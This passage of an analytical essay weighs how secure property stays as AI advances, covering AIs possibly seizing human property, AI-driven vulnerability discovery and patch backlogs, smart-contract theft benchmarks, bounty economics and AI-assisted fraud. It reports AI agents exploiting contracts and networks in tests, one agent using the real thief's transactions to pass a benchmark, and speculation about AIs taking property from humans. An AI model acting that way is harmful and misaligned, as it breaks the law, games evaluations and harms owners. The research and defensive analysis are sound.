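*on owning galaxies*, a LessWrong post, criticizes a stronger version of this idea. Some writers, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, reportedly expect property rights to survive superintelligence to the point that people could trade OpenAI shares for moons and galaxies. The post attributes this belief to a lack of imagination. The post's supporters question why an AI that could keep the universe for itself would give it to the people who built it.

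One reply is that AIs may keep obeying the law and their developers' published rules, and that during a rapid transition nobody would have time to replace the existing economy. Unlike Assadi's argument, this one relies on AIs doing as they are told. Such obedience would give a great deal of power to whoever writes the rules. An ordinary shareholder in an AI company has no direct say over what its systems value, and the few people who do could become a new ruling class.

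*dos capital* makes a related objection to an essay that assumes secure property while recommending heavy taxes on wealth. If governments on Earth would override property rights for a good cause, it seems odd to expect everyone to respect those rights forever across galaxies. The post also quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that people assume, without saying so, that human property rights will survive.

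Assadi's condition is another reason to doubt the bolder version. A family's house is worth little to AIs that already own most of an economy, so they might leave it alone even if taking it posed only a small risk to their own property. A human claim to a large share of the galaxies would be worth far more, so AIs would respect it only if they had much more to fear from taking it.

### Lost trade as part of the price of theft

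In the break-even condition, shared interest in property adds the loss of future trade to the cost of an attempt. Suppose an AI could steal $10,000 but would lose $20,000 of future business if others found out. Leaving other costs aside, the theft pays only if the chance of discovery is below 50 percent. If the chance is 10 percent, the expected loss is $2,000, so the AI makes $8,000 on average.

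Trade therefore gives little protection against secret theft. It also does little when a thief can deny the theft, for instance by blaming a software error or producing a forged contract, because trading partners may not know whom to avoid. A thief who won't need to trade again, such as an AI that has taken everything it needs or a person who empties one crypto wallet and disappears, has no future business to lose. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes an extreme case in which an aggressor conquers an occupied galaxy and its neighbors don't learn of it for millions of years.

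Fear of damaging the whole system of property deters a single thief even less. If a theft does $1 million of damage to general confidence and a million traders, including the thief, share the loss equally, the thief loses $1. Burglars today also benefit from secure property, and they steal anyway. Assadi's argument is more convincing for a coalition considering mass seizure, since its members would bear much of the damage. Owners would still need locks, banks and police to protect against ordinary theft.

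The protection also depends on the kind of property. A share is worth something only while courts and companies recognize it, so AIs that destroyed the legal system would gain nothing by taking share certificates. But a power station would still produce electricity for whoever held it.

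## Hacking: whether flaws are fixed faster than they are used

A thief can break into a bank's computers through a flaw in its software. Customers are safe from that flaw if somebody fixes it before a thief uses it. Defenders have to find the flaw, confirm it is real, report it to whoever maintains the software, write a patch and install it on every affected machine. Attackers can find the flaw first or learn of it from the patch.

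People who find a flaw conventionally wait before publishing the details so that defenders have time to fix it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they normally wait 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if the patch is ready sooner. Defenders lose this head start if an attacker finds the same flaw independently or somebody leaks it.

AI could speed up both attackers and defenders and still leave owners worse off. Suppose attackers take an average of A days to start using a newly found flaw, and defenders take an average of R days to get a patch installed. If each side has a constant chance of finishing on any given day, attackers finish first with probability R/(A + R). If A is 600 and R is 60, that probability is about 9 percent, and it doesn't change if both sides become ten times faster.

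But if 50 of the defenders' 60 days go to testing and installing the patch, and AI speeds up only the other ten, A falls to 60 while R falls only to 51, so attackers finish first 46 percent of the time. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance seems real. AI has made finding flaws much faster, while most of the later steps still depend on people.

### What Project Glasswing found

In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave organizations that run important software early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model. By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (those of high or critical severity). Several partners told Anthropic they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare alone found 2,000, of which 400 were serious.

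Anthropic also searched for flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. One of the flaws it found was in wolfSSL, a security component in billions of devices. An attacker could have used it to set up a fake bank website that looked legitimate to customers. wolfSSL's maintainers have patched the flaw, but a device remains exposed until somebody installs the new version.

The number of flaws found later rose sharply. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic's own open-source scanning found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of these were serious. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the partners found the 129,000 in their own systems.

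Far less information is available about repairs. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports more than 9,300 patches released so far, or about one for every 14 flaws. This is only a rough repair rate, because one patch can fix several flaws and a company may reasonably leave a minor flaw unfixed. The partners' figures also come from only 33 organizations, and Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher.

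Outsiders can't check most of this. After the May update, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic wouldn't release details and that almost none of the flaws had patches. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about that, attackers may not need Mythos to find the same flaws.

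### Why so few flaws have patches

Anthropic's records are more open for open-source software. On November 2, Anthropic (2026) published these totals for everything its models had found there over the previous year:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
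| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without an outside check, so each row isn't a subset of the one above. By November, maintainers had patched only about 12 percent of what Anthropic had reported to them. In May, they had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported, or 14 percent, and Anthropic expected many more patches soon because most of the 90-day periods had only just begun. The share hasn't risen since, although the November figure includes minor flaws and some very recent reports.

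Anthropic also said in May that a serious flaw took an average of two weeks to patch. This average may make patching look faster than it is, because it leaves out the 455 of the 530 flaws that were still unpatched at that point.

The work that AI has not removed is mostly checking. Somebody has to reproduce each flaw, decide how serious it is, see whether a fix already exists and write to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maintainers then have to design a patch. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

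Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, has followed these repairs closely. VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, so it too has an interest in the subject. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, only 15 more than in September. The ledger and Anthropic's published totals have disagreed for months. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reported that in September the totals showed 421 patched flaws while the ledger showed 202. He suspected that Anthropic hadn't reviewed the ledger carefully.

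Even on the more favorable count, the backlog is large. The number of patches rose from 421 to 629 in about two months, or roughly 100 a month. At that pace, maintainers would need more than three years to work through the reports they already have.

But many of those reports don't need a patch. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that the company's rate of confirmed findings, now 94 percent, includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainers won't fix. Garrity found in September that, of the flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5 percent serious and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the founder of cURL received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were of low severity.

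In October, Anthropic responded to the backlog by offering maintainers a tool that lets them request scans and sort the results themselves. This removes the delay at Anthropic but shifts the checking to maintainers, who were already overloaded. Paying for another maintainer might help a volunteer project more than reporting another thousand possible flaws.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Flaws in PHP, the web programming language, show how AI can make an old weakness exploitable. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which relays reporting by WIRED and The Guardian, says researchers had identified some of the underlying problems in 2024 but judged them too complex to exploit. In early August 2026, the security firm Calif built working exploits using both AI tools and its own expertise. A researcher at Wiz, another security firm, told WIRED that a human attacker could not have used the bug before.

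Defenders may therefore have to review flaws they once had good reason to ignore. They chose which flaws to leave unfixed based on what a human attacker could do, which is no longer the right test.

OpenAI and Wiz later found the PHP flaws independently of Calif. Guo and colleagues had questioned whether attackers and defenders who search the same program with AI will find the same flaws, and in this case several groups did. This is only one case, and a famous one, but it suggests that attackers may soon find a flaw that is still waiting for a defender to fix it.

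PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* describes a two-month effort in which OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and several governments helped them prepare before anyone announced the flaws. The flaws stayed secret for most of that time, but Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit PHP four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* that somebody then leaked the details before the planned announcement.

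PHP released its patches on October 21. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the public announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and then millions. Attackers made many of these attempts before careful companies had worked out whether and how to update. InfoQ describes website operators spending the day finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether they had installed it. Many commercial products contain PHP without the buyer knowing, so some organizations had to ask their suppliers first.

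Cloudflare filtered hostile requests before they could reach its customers' websites. EconoTimes' *Cloudflare Enabled PHP Firewall Protections Before Oct. 21 Fixes* (2026) reports that Cloudflare turned the filter on at 11:02 p.m. Eastern time on October 20, after seeing traffic aimed at the flaws. Customers on its free plan got the filter too. The filter gives people time to install the patch, but it doesn't remove the flaws, and an attacker may find a request that gets past it.

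The damage seems to have been small, much less than the millions of attempts alone would suggest. The PHP Foundation told WIRED that it had seen no successful exploitation by October 24. Amazon said attackers were exploiting the flaw broadly, although that could refer to attempts. A few days is too short to rule out unnoticed break-ins. Precautions were also disruptive. The British government took 32 services offline, mostly while it installed updates.

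### Attackers use few flaws, but owners fix those slowly

Most flaws never lead to a theft. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalog of vulnerabilities to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had used two of them, or 0.45 percent. An earlier analysis by Garrity, which CyberScoop reported, found no sign that attackers in the first half of 2026 were more likely to use flaws found with AI than other flaws. But Glasswing had existed for less than half of that period.

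The 0.45 percent figure could understate or overstate the danger. Attackers may have used other flaws without anyone noticing, and they will have more chances as time passes. But defenders generally already know about a flaw when it enters the catalog, which makes it less useful to a thief. Even if the rate is right, attackers could still use many flaws. The same share of the 129,000 flaws that Glasswing partners found would be about 580.

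Owners, then, don't have to fix every flaw before attackers could use it, but they do have to fix the few that attackers will use, and they often fail to. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, in which organizations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the critical flaws on a list of those known to be under attack. Owners don't need AI to discover these flaws, and in most cases they only have to install a patch. An AI agent that found the right 20 patches for a company and installed them within days might protect customers better than one that found 1,000 new flaws.

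Choosing which flaws to fix first may get harder, however. Siddharth Deshpande of the security company Palo Alto Networks told The Straits Times that AI agents can combine several minor flaws into a major attack, while organizations tend to fix the serious ones first. A company that ranks flaws by severity could then leave unfixed the ones an attacker needs.

### Attacks with somebody defending

Finding and using a flaw only gets an attacker into the network. In September, Palo Alto Networks said it had responded to a case in which a person used a frontier AI model to break into a company's network autonomously in under ten hours. It estimated that several human attackers would have needed about two weeks. Microsoft reported in October that, with AI, finding login details, moving deeper into a network and stealing data took minutes instead of days. Both companies sell security products, but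 they also see many real attacks.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models carry out cyberattacks with many steps, using simulations called cyber ranges. One range has 32 steps. Anthropic said in May that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's ranges from start to finish. Anthropic didn't give a success rate or say whether anyone was trying to stop the model.

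Active defenders could greatly reduce the chance that a long attack succeeds. If an AI attacker has a 98 percent chance of getting through each of 32 steps and one failure ends the attempt, it has about a 52 percent chance of completing them all. If defenders cut the chance at each step to 90 percent, the chance of completing the attack falls to about 3 percent. Having many steps gives much less protection if the attacker can retry a failed step.

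Anthropic has since tested a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, on ten challenges in planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. With the safeguards used for approved attack testers, the model completed 34 of 50 trials, Help Net Security reports. With the safeguards ordinary users get, Anthropic's system blocked all 50 at the first prompt. This suggests the model can carry out long attacks fairly often, but the benchmark doesn't show how it would do against a bank with people watching for intruders.

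*Cybersecurity AI*, the contest in which attack and defense came out nearly equal, did have both sides at work. In each of 23 matches in 2025, two teams got identical computers with flaws in them. Each team ran two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 for 15 minutes, one to defend its own computer and one to attack the other team's. *Cybersecurity AI* compares four results across the 46 teams:

| Result | Teams | Share |
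|---|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's computer | 13 | 28.3% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept the service fully running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Did both and suffered no break-in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defense looks almost twice as successful as attack if patching the flaw is enough to count as success. The advantage disappears when the defender also has to keep the service running, as a bank does. Of the 11 matches that had a winner, only three were decided by files captured from the other side. The other eight went to the team that had kept its service running better.

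The contest doesn't prove that attack and defense are equal. The gap between seven clean defenses and 13 successful attacks is large, but with only 46 teams it could be chance. Defenders started with full control of their own computers, while attackers got only an address, and some of the seven defenses may have stayed clean because the attackers never found a way in. The model is also old now. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the tool they tested, and they end by urging defenders to adopt tools like it.

 

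Defenders can also make an attacker's job harder without changing the service, by planting decoys such as a file of login details that sets off an alarm when opened. Decoys from the firm Horizon3 fooled AI models 78.5 percent of the time and human hackers 37 percent of the time. Some of the models were fooled more than 90 percent of the time. Horizon3 says the models tend to open such files because they learned about security mostly from public material, where the examples teach them to do so.

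If a network had three decoy files and each worked independently at these rates, about 25 percent of human attackers would get past all three, but only 1 percent of the AI models would. Horizon3's chief executive told The Straits Times that good decoys and a quick response could make AI attackers "completely obsolete".

This goes well beyond the evidence, and Horizon3 sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about AI attackers. He also said that a capable attacker may recognize the deception. He expects research on how easily AI models are deceived to become a major subject within two years, and attackers can read that research too. A decoy also protects only owners who have a person or an agent to respond to the alarm.

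### Well-kept software

Defenders seem to be ahead where one organization owns the code, employs people to fix it and can send updates to every user. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Companies using another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says they patched faster than open-source projects mainly because they were repairing their own code and didn't have to go through volunteers.

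Large suppliers are also releasing more fixes. Microsoft's July update covered a record 622 vulnerabilities, according to CyberScoop. More patches take more work to install, but browsers and phones can do most of that work automatically. The large American firms with early access to Mythos Preview also kept fixing flaws as quickly as before, with no rise in the number exploited.

A customer of a big, competent bank therefore has some reason to expect AI to make the bank's own software safer. The weaker points are likely to be the bank's smaller suppliers and any old systems it can't take offline.

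### Neglected software

The outlook is much worse for software that nobody maintains. Wiz said the PHP flaws affected every version from the past decade, but the project patched only four release lines. IBTimes UK's *Millions of Websites Could Be at Risk* (2026) points out that older installations may not get routine security fixes, and that a website's visitors generally can't repair it.

Patches for supported software can even hurt owners who still run old versions, because each patch gives attackers a clue to a flaw that may remain in the old version for as long as anyone runs it. If a small landlord's booking site uses PHP from 2017, thieves may have learned how to break into it from the October patches, which do not protect the site.

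Carlini and colleagues' search of little-used browser extensions suggests that such a site may also no longer be too small to be worth attacking. The owner could move to a hosting company that handles updates, or put the site behind a filter like Cloudflare's. Both are cheap, but somebody has to know that the site needs them. Equipment that can't be updated, such as an old medical device or a building's door controller, may have to be replaced or disconnected.

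### How long the transition might last

Anthropic, like Buterin, expects that developers will eventually catch most flaws before they release software. But it warns that the period before then is risky, because people are finding flaws quickly and patching them slowly. Anthropic limited who could use its Mythos model, which gave some defenders a head start, but it expected other companies to have similar models soon.

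The length of this period depends on how fast defenders remove old flaws and developers add new ones. If a program has 1,000 flaws and its developers add 100 and fix 10 percent each year, the number stays at 1,000. If AI lets them fix 50 percent a year, it falls to 600 after one year, 400 after two and 300 after three, and eventually settles at 200. To get below 200, they would have to fix a larger share each year or add fewer.

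These figures are also invented, but they show why a burst of repairs isn't enough. Jake Williams, a security specialist, told WIRED that more long-lived bugs will surface but that "there’s only so much of this low-hanging fruit." That is encouraging for mature programs whose developers check new code carefully, but less so for a company that uses AI to write twice as much code without checking it any better.

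Repairs can also be incomplete. Two days after the October patches, the PHP project published an advisory about a related flaw that affected even fully updated versions, which it planned to fix in its next regular release. Cloudflare's filter covered the known attacks for sites with the usual settings. Other sites had to wait for the fix, even if they were fully updated on October 21.

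## Digital money: what an automated theft costs and yields

With digital money, researchers can put measured prices into the break-even condition. Much of this money sits in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money without a person approving each payment. They run on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. A thief can often take money directly through a flaw in a contract, without then having to search a network or get past a bank's checks.

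Researchers can copy a blockchain as it stood on a past day and let an AI agent try to steal from a smart contract in the copy. They can then measure what the attempt cost in computing and what the stolen money would have been worth, and nobody loses anything. Bank accounts are much harder to test this way.

Contracts are also unusually open to inspection, because developers often publish the code so that customers can check it. *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026) warns that thieves can now feed the same code to automated searches for flaws. Hiding the code would not make a contract safe. In about a fifth of the 541 real thefts collected in *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the contract's source code was not public.

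### Robbing copies of real contracts

Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, tested six AI models on 36 contracts that thieves had robbed between April 2021 and April 2025. Each model tried each contract twice, and at least one attempt succeeded against 26 contracts, including 63 percent of the 27 from an existing benchmark. An attempt cost between $0.01 and $3.59 on average, depending on the model. The most expensive model succeeded in 54 percent of its attempts and the cheap ones in roughly 15 to 18 percent.

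The 432 attempts cost about $335 in total, and the best thefts would have brought in $9.33 million. But a single contract accounted for $8.59 million of that, and the researchers knew in advance that every contract on their list was worth robbing.

Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran a larger test for Anthropic in 2025, using 405 contracts that thieves had robbed since 2020. Ten models together exploited 207 of them, for a simulated $550 million. Some models' training data might have included accounts of these thefts, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts robbed after the models' training data ended. Three models exploited 19 of these, worth up to $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92 percent of that value.

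A thief first has to find vulnerable contracts. To measure the cost of searching, Xiao and colleagues had two models examine 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws, again in simulation. Each model found two exploitable flaws. Searching with GPT-5 cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, and the flaws were worth $3,694. That left an average profit of $109 per flaw, before labor costs.

AI models robbed about half of the contracts that thieves had already robbed, but only 0.07 percent of ordinary ones. The lower rate is closer to what a thief faces, and at that rate automated theft was barely profitable in October 2025. Xiao and colleagues expected the cost of automated theft to fall quickly, because a thief could skip unpromising contracts and newer models needed less computing for each success.

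### Stealing and repairing

EVMbench, a test by OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm, also measures defense. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), the test contains 117 serious flaws from 40 audits of contract code. Agents have to find flaws, repair them without breaking the contract, or use them to take the money. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71 percent on theft, compared with 33.3 percent for GPT-5, which came out about six months earlier.

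The first published version of EVMbench contained 120 smart contract flaws. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* gives the best scores for finding and repairing them, and Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* gives the number of flaws in each part of the benchmark. The table lists these figures alongside the results of Huang and colleagues, who tested newer models on real thefts.

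| Task | EVMbench, first version | CyberChainBench |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 45.6% (120 flaws) | 37.5% (541 thefts) |
| Repair it | 41.5% (45 flaws) | 23.4% (94 thefts) |
| Take the money | 72.2% (24 flaws) | 43.7% (200 thefts) |

In both tests, AI was better at taking the money than at finding or repairing flaws. According to OpenAI, this is because a thief's agent has a clear goal and can keep trying until the money is gone. An agent looking for flaws sometimes stops after finding one, and an agent repairing a contract has to keep everything else working. In Huang and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro's repairs blocked 98.9 percent of the attacks, but only 1.1 percent of the repairs also let every legitimate payment through.

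The columns compare attack with defense only roughly, because the three tasks use different samples. Huang and colleagues also told the attacking agents where the flaw was, and scored theft as the average share of the real thief's profit that the agents took. But they gave the repairing agents even more help, including a record of the actual attack, and those agents still did worse.

The cost of running an AI agent isn't much of a barrier to theft. The best agent in Huang and colleagues' test cost $2.39 per smart contract to run and took a simulated $57.4 million from 200 contracts. DeepSeek V4 scored 36.6 percent at $0.37 per contract.

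### How far to trust the success rates

OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits smart contracts, reviewed EVMbench and found at least four vulnerabilities that were labeled high severity but that nobody could exploit in practice. OpenAI itself says the most heavily used contracts get more scrutiny than those in the test and may be harder to steal from.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*. They collected 22 thefts that happened after every tested model was released, so no model could have learned about them in training. The best agent found 65 percent of the flaws. Five agents then tried to rob all 22 contracts, with six hours for each, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit.

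Two months later, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported almost the opposite in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview stole from all 12 contracts in a set of thefts reported after January 1, 2026, taking a simulated $35 million. It had eight tries at each contract.

A better model can explain only part of the difference. Claude Opus 4.5 robbed 13 of 20 recent contracts in Xiao and colleagues' test, while the newer Opus 4.6 robbed none of the 22 in Peng and colleagues' test. The tests used different contracts and gave the agents different amounts of help. Xiao and colleagues supplied the contract's code, details of what it held and a large starting balance, while Peng and colleagues made their agents gather and prepare more for themselves. A determined thief would build the more helpful setup, so the higher success rates are probably a better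 guide to what a skilled thief can do with AI. Opus 4.6's result may be closer to what a beginner would get by simply asking.

However, some tests give an AI help that it would not have in a new theft. In a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, GPT-5.4 at first robbed 10 of 20 contracts that had suffered a difficult kind of theft. The researchers then found that it had looked up and used the real thief's transactions. After they blocked that access, it robbed only two, as MPost's *When AI Agent Finds The Bug But Can’t Break The System* reports. Written guidance raised the success rate to 70 percent, but the guidance came from the same 20 thefts, so it might help less with a new one.

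In Anthropic's simulated tests, the amount AI models stole also grew very fast. Xiao and colleagues found that it doubled about every 1.3 months over a year, and Cheng and colleagues found a doubling time of 0.7 months for models since Opus 4.5. These figures exaggerate the growth in skill, because the total depends mostly on whether a model can rob the two or three richest contracts. A model can double its total by learning to rob one more rich contract.

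### Why stealing pays better than reporting

Someone who finds a flaw in a contract can take the money or report the flaw for a reward, called a bounty. A typical bounty is 10 percent of what a thief could have stolen.

Gervais and Zhou work out what this does to the incentive to search. They suppose that thieves and honest searchers use the same AI at $3 per scan, that one contract in 1,000 has an exploitable flaw, and that each side has an even chance of finding it first. If a contract holds V dollars, the expected profit from one scan is

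- 0.001 × V/2 − 3 for the thief,
- 0.001 × 0.1V/2 − 3 for the honest searcher.

The thief breaks even when V is $6,000 and the honest searcher when it is $60,000. If AI becomes equally cheaper for both, both thresholds fall, but the searcher's stays ten times the thief's because the searcher earns a tenth as much for the same work.

Many real thefts fall between the two thresholds. The median theft in Huang and colleagues' collection brought in $49,000. On these assumptions, a person searching for contracts of that value would profit from stealing but lose money by reporting.

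In Xiao and colleagues' search of new contracts, GPT-5 found two flaws worth $3,694 at a measured cost of $3,476. A thief would have made $218, while an honest searcher paid a 10 percent bounty would have received $369 and lost more than $3,100 overall. GPT-5 could exploit a flaw in 0.07 percent of the contracts, close to the 0.1 percent that Gervais and Zhou assumed.

The gap can widen over time. Gervais and Zhou point out that a $100,000 theft would pay for about 33,000 more scans, while the bounty on the same flaw would pay for about 3,300. Thieves could therefore search far more contracts using their proceeds than honest searchers could using bounties.

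The model leaves out the thief's other expenses, such as moving the money secretly. If that takes half of the money, the thief's threshold rises to $12,000 and the gap shrinks from tenfold to fivefold. Fear of prison, which the model also leaves out, would shrink it further.

Larger bounties proportionally lower the contract value at which an honest searcher breaks even, to $24,000 with a 25 percent bounty and $12,000 with a 50 percent bounty. Paying half of a contract's value for a report could be worth it, since the alternative may be losing all of it. Bounties that large might tempt a developer to plant a flaw and have a friend report it. They would also attract worthless reports, like those that overwhelmed cURL's maintainers, although a contract's owner can test a claimed theft automatically on a copy of the blockchain.

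### Scanning before launch

Owners have a stronger incentive than bounty hunters to scan their own contracts, because they save the whole amount at risk. Before launch, they also don't have to race a thief. If a scan costs $3 and one contract in 1,000 has a flaw that a thief would otherwise use, scanning is worthwhile for any contract that will hold more than $3,000, which is half the thief's threshold. The calculation assumes that the scan catches the flaw and leaves out the cost of repairing it and checking false alarms.

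Widespread scanning would also make searching less profitable for thieves. In Gervais and Zhou's model, if scanning removed nine out of ten exploitable flaws, a thief would need contracts worth $60,000 to break even. But an honest searcher would need contracts worth $600,000, so fewer people would look for the remaining flaws.

A clean scan doesn't protect a contract forever. Thieves can scan it again for a few dollars whenever a better model comes out, and the owner may be unable to fix a flaw they find. Only 153 of the 541 robbed contracts in Huang and colleagues' collection were designed to let the developer replace the code. With the others, the owner would have to get the money out before the thief did.

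Speed matters even when an honest person finds the flaw. Among the contracts whose history Gervais and Zhou could reconstruct, half had been vulnerable for more than 24 days before the theft. They estimate that their best model had a 46.5 percent chance of producing a working exploit before the theft if it started as soon as the flaw appeared. Starting a week later reduced the chance to 21 percent. These thieves probably worked without such tools, so defenders may now have less time.

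It can be hard to warn a contract's developers about a flaw. When Xiao and colleagues found flaws in two contracts, the developers of one didn't answer, and the researchers couldn't find a way to reach the developer of the other. An anonymous rescuer took the money out of the first contract and returned it to its owners. Four days after the researchers found the flaw in the second, a thief who had found it independently took about $1,000.

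### What thieves have actually taken

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the crypto exchange Bybit. It was the largest theft of the year, and it didn't depend on finding a coding mistake in a contract. *Prompt to Pwn* (2025) describes it as an exploit of the exchange's wallet, which needed approval from several people, and says the attackers were able to replace the wallet's code. They did this by tampering with the web page that Bybit's staff used to review transfers, so the staff approved something other than what they saw. The FBI blamed North Korea.

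That one theft was larger than the $1.1 billion total for all the thefts in Huang and colleagues' collection. Their list leaves out many thefts, but the comparison suggests that better contract code would have prevented only some of the largest losses. None of these tests covered deceived staff or stolen keys, because the simulated agents could attack only the contract.

Xiao and colleagues report that in November 2025 a thief used a rounding error in the code of Balancer, a trading service, to take more than $120 million from its customers. They presume that skilled people committed the thefts of 2025, and estimate that AI agents could have carried out more than half of them without help.

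Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink* describes two thefts in April 2026 totaling almost $600 million. Investigators widely suspect groups linked to North Korea. TRM Labs, a firm that traces stolen crypto, thinks the thieves used AI to choose targets and design the attacks. Using AI this way points to flaws in software more than to deceived staff, though one theft can involve both.

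Nobody has proved that AI played a part. TRM's investigator judged it highly likely because the attacks were much more sophisticated than earlier ones. Other researchers told Bloomberg that the sudden rise in thefts was itself a clear sign of AI, though they found nothing to suggest that the thieves had access to Mythos. But if they infer AI use from the rise, the rise can't also be evidence that AI causes more theft.

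The number of thefts from decentralized finance (lending and trading services that run on smart contracts) reached a record in April, almost double the March figure, and most were small. The break-even model predicts this pattern when searching gets cheaper, because contracts that were once too small to rob become worth scanning. Other explanations are possible, and one month of data is limited evidence.

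The two large thefts took less than half a percent of the $130 billion in that sector. Frightened investors withdrew far more, about $9 billion in two days, from a lending service that the thieves had used to launder some of the proceeds but had not targeted.

Basis Desk's *Crypto Execs Warn of Autonomous AI Exploit Surge* (2026), an AI-written news item, puts this year's crypto thefts above $7.5 billion by November 18. That figure needs confirmation, but if it is even roughly right, most of the year's losses came from thefts other than April's.

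### Transfers that nobody can undo

These thefts do lasting harm because blockchain transfers, unlike bank payments and land titles, are usually final. Once the computers that keep the record accept a transfer, no single bank or judge can reverse it. Peng and colleagues note that thefts from contracts are often instant and irreversible.

Thefts of digital money can sometimes be blocked or reversed. Companies that issue some dollar-linked tokens can freeze them, though a quick thief will swap them for something else first. In 2016, most of Ethereum's users agreed to alter the transaction record to undo a theft from a fund called The DAO. A minority refused and kept the old record going as a separate currency, and few thefts are large enough to justify such a split.

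Finality benefits honest owners. A seller who receives a final payment doesn't have to worry that the buyer will cancel it after taking the goods or that an official will quietly reverse it. Most protections that owners could add to digital money would make payments slower or less certain.

A spending limit is the simplest example. Suppose a wallet holds $10,000 and allows withdrawals of up to $500 a day. A thief who steals the key and goes unnoticed for three days gets $1,500. But an owner who needs $5,000 for a roof repair has to wait ten days. Larger payments could instead go through after a one-day delay, during which the owner or a defensive agent could cancel them. Cancelling has to require a separate key, because otherwise a thief with the first key could cancel the owner's attempts to move the money to safety.

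Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how often it stops a theft. If one payment in 10,000 is a theft of $10,000, stopping every such theft saves an average of $1 per payment. A delay that costs honest users more than that makes them worse off on average. People can usually wait a day to withdraw savings, but a trader may lose far more than $1 if the price moves during the delay.

Contracts that hold many people's money need protection that works before anyone can react. Nearly all the thefts Huang and colleagues studied took a single transaction, so the money was gone before a person could read an alarm. If a contract holding $100 million let out at most 5 percent an hour, a thief could take $5 million in the first hour, and someone might stop the rest. The same limit would also delay honest depositors during a panic like the one in April, because withdrawing everything would take 20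 hours.

A freeze works faster than a limit, but somebody must have the power to impose it. That person could make a mistake, use the power against a customer, or lose control of it to a thief. The power to replace a contract's code carries the same risks. Developers need it to repair flaws, but the thieves who robbed Bybit used it to take $1.5 billion.

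## Fraud: deceiving owners and the agents that act for them

The thieves who robbed Bybit tricked its staff into approving the transfer. Fraud generally works by deceiving the owner, or a person or AI agent acting for the owner, into handing over the property, so even flawless software will carry out the theft.

British banks count the two kinds of theft separately. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which collects figures from the banking industry, calls a payment unauthorised if someone other than the account holder makes it, for example with stolen card details, and authorised if a criminal tricks the account holder into making it. Criminals also use deception to make unauthorised payments, now often by talking customers into revealing the one-time passcodes that banks send them to confirm card payments.

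### Talking to people who never pay

A scammer can send a million emails for very little, but somebody has to deal with the replies. Cormac Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (2012) analyzes this as a sorting problem. Some people who reply will eventually pay and others never will, and the scammer can't easily tell them apart. According to StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012), a summary on a New Zealand statistics blog, the largest cost is dealing with people who answer the first email, then realize it's a scam and drop out.

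Most people find an email about a lost West African fortune ridiculous. Herley argues that this helps the scammer, because hardly anyone replies except the most gullible, so the scammer wastes less time on people who won't pay.

AI makes conversation cheaper, so a scam can break even at a lower success rate. Suppose each victim pays $2,000 and each conversation costs $20 in labor. The scammer breaks even if one conversation in 100 ends in a payment. If an AI model can hold the conversation for $0.20, one in 10,000 is enough.

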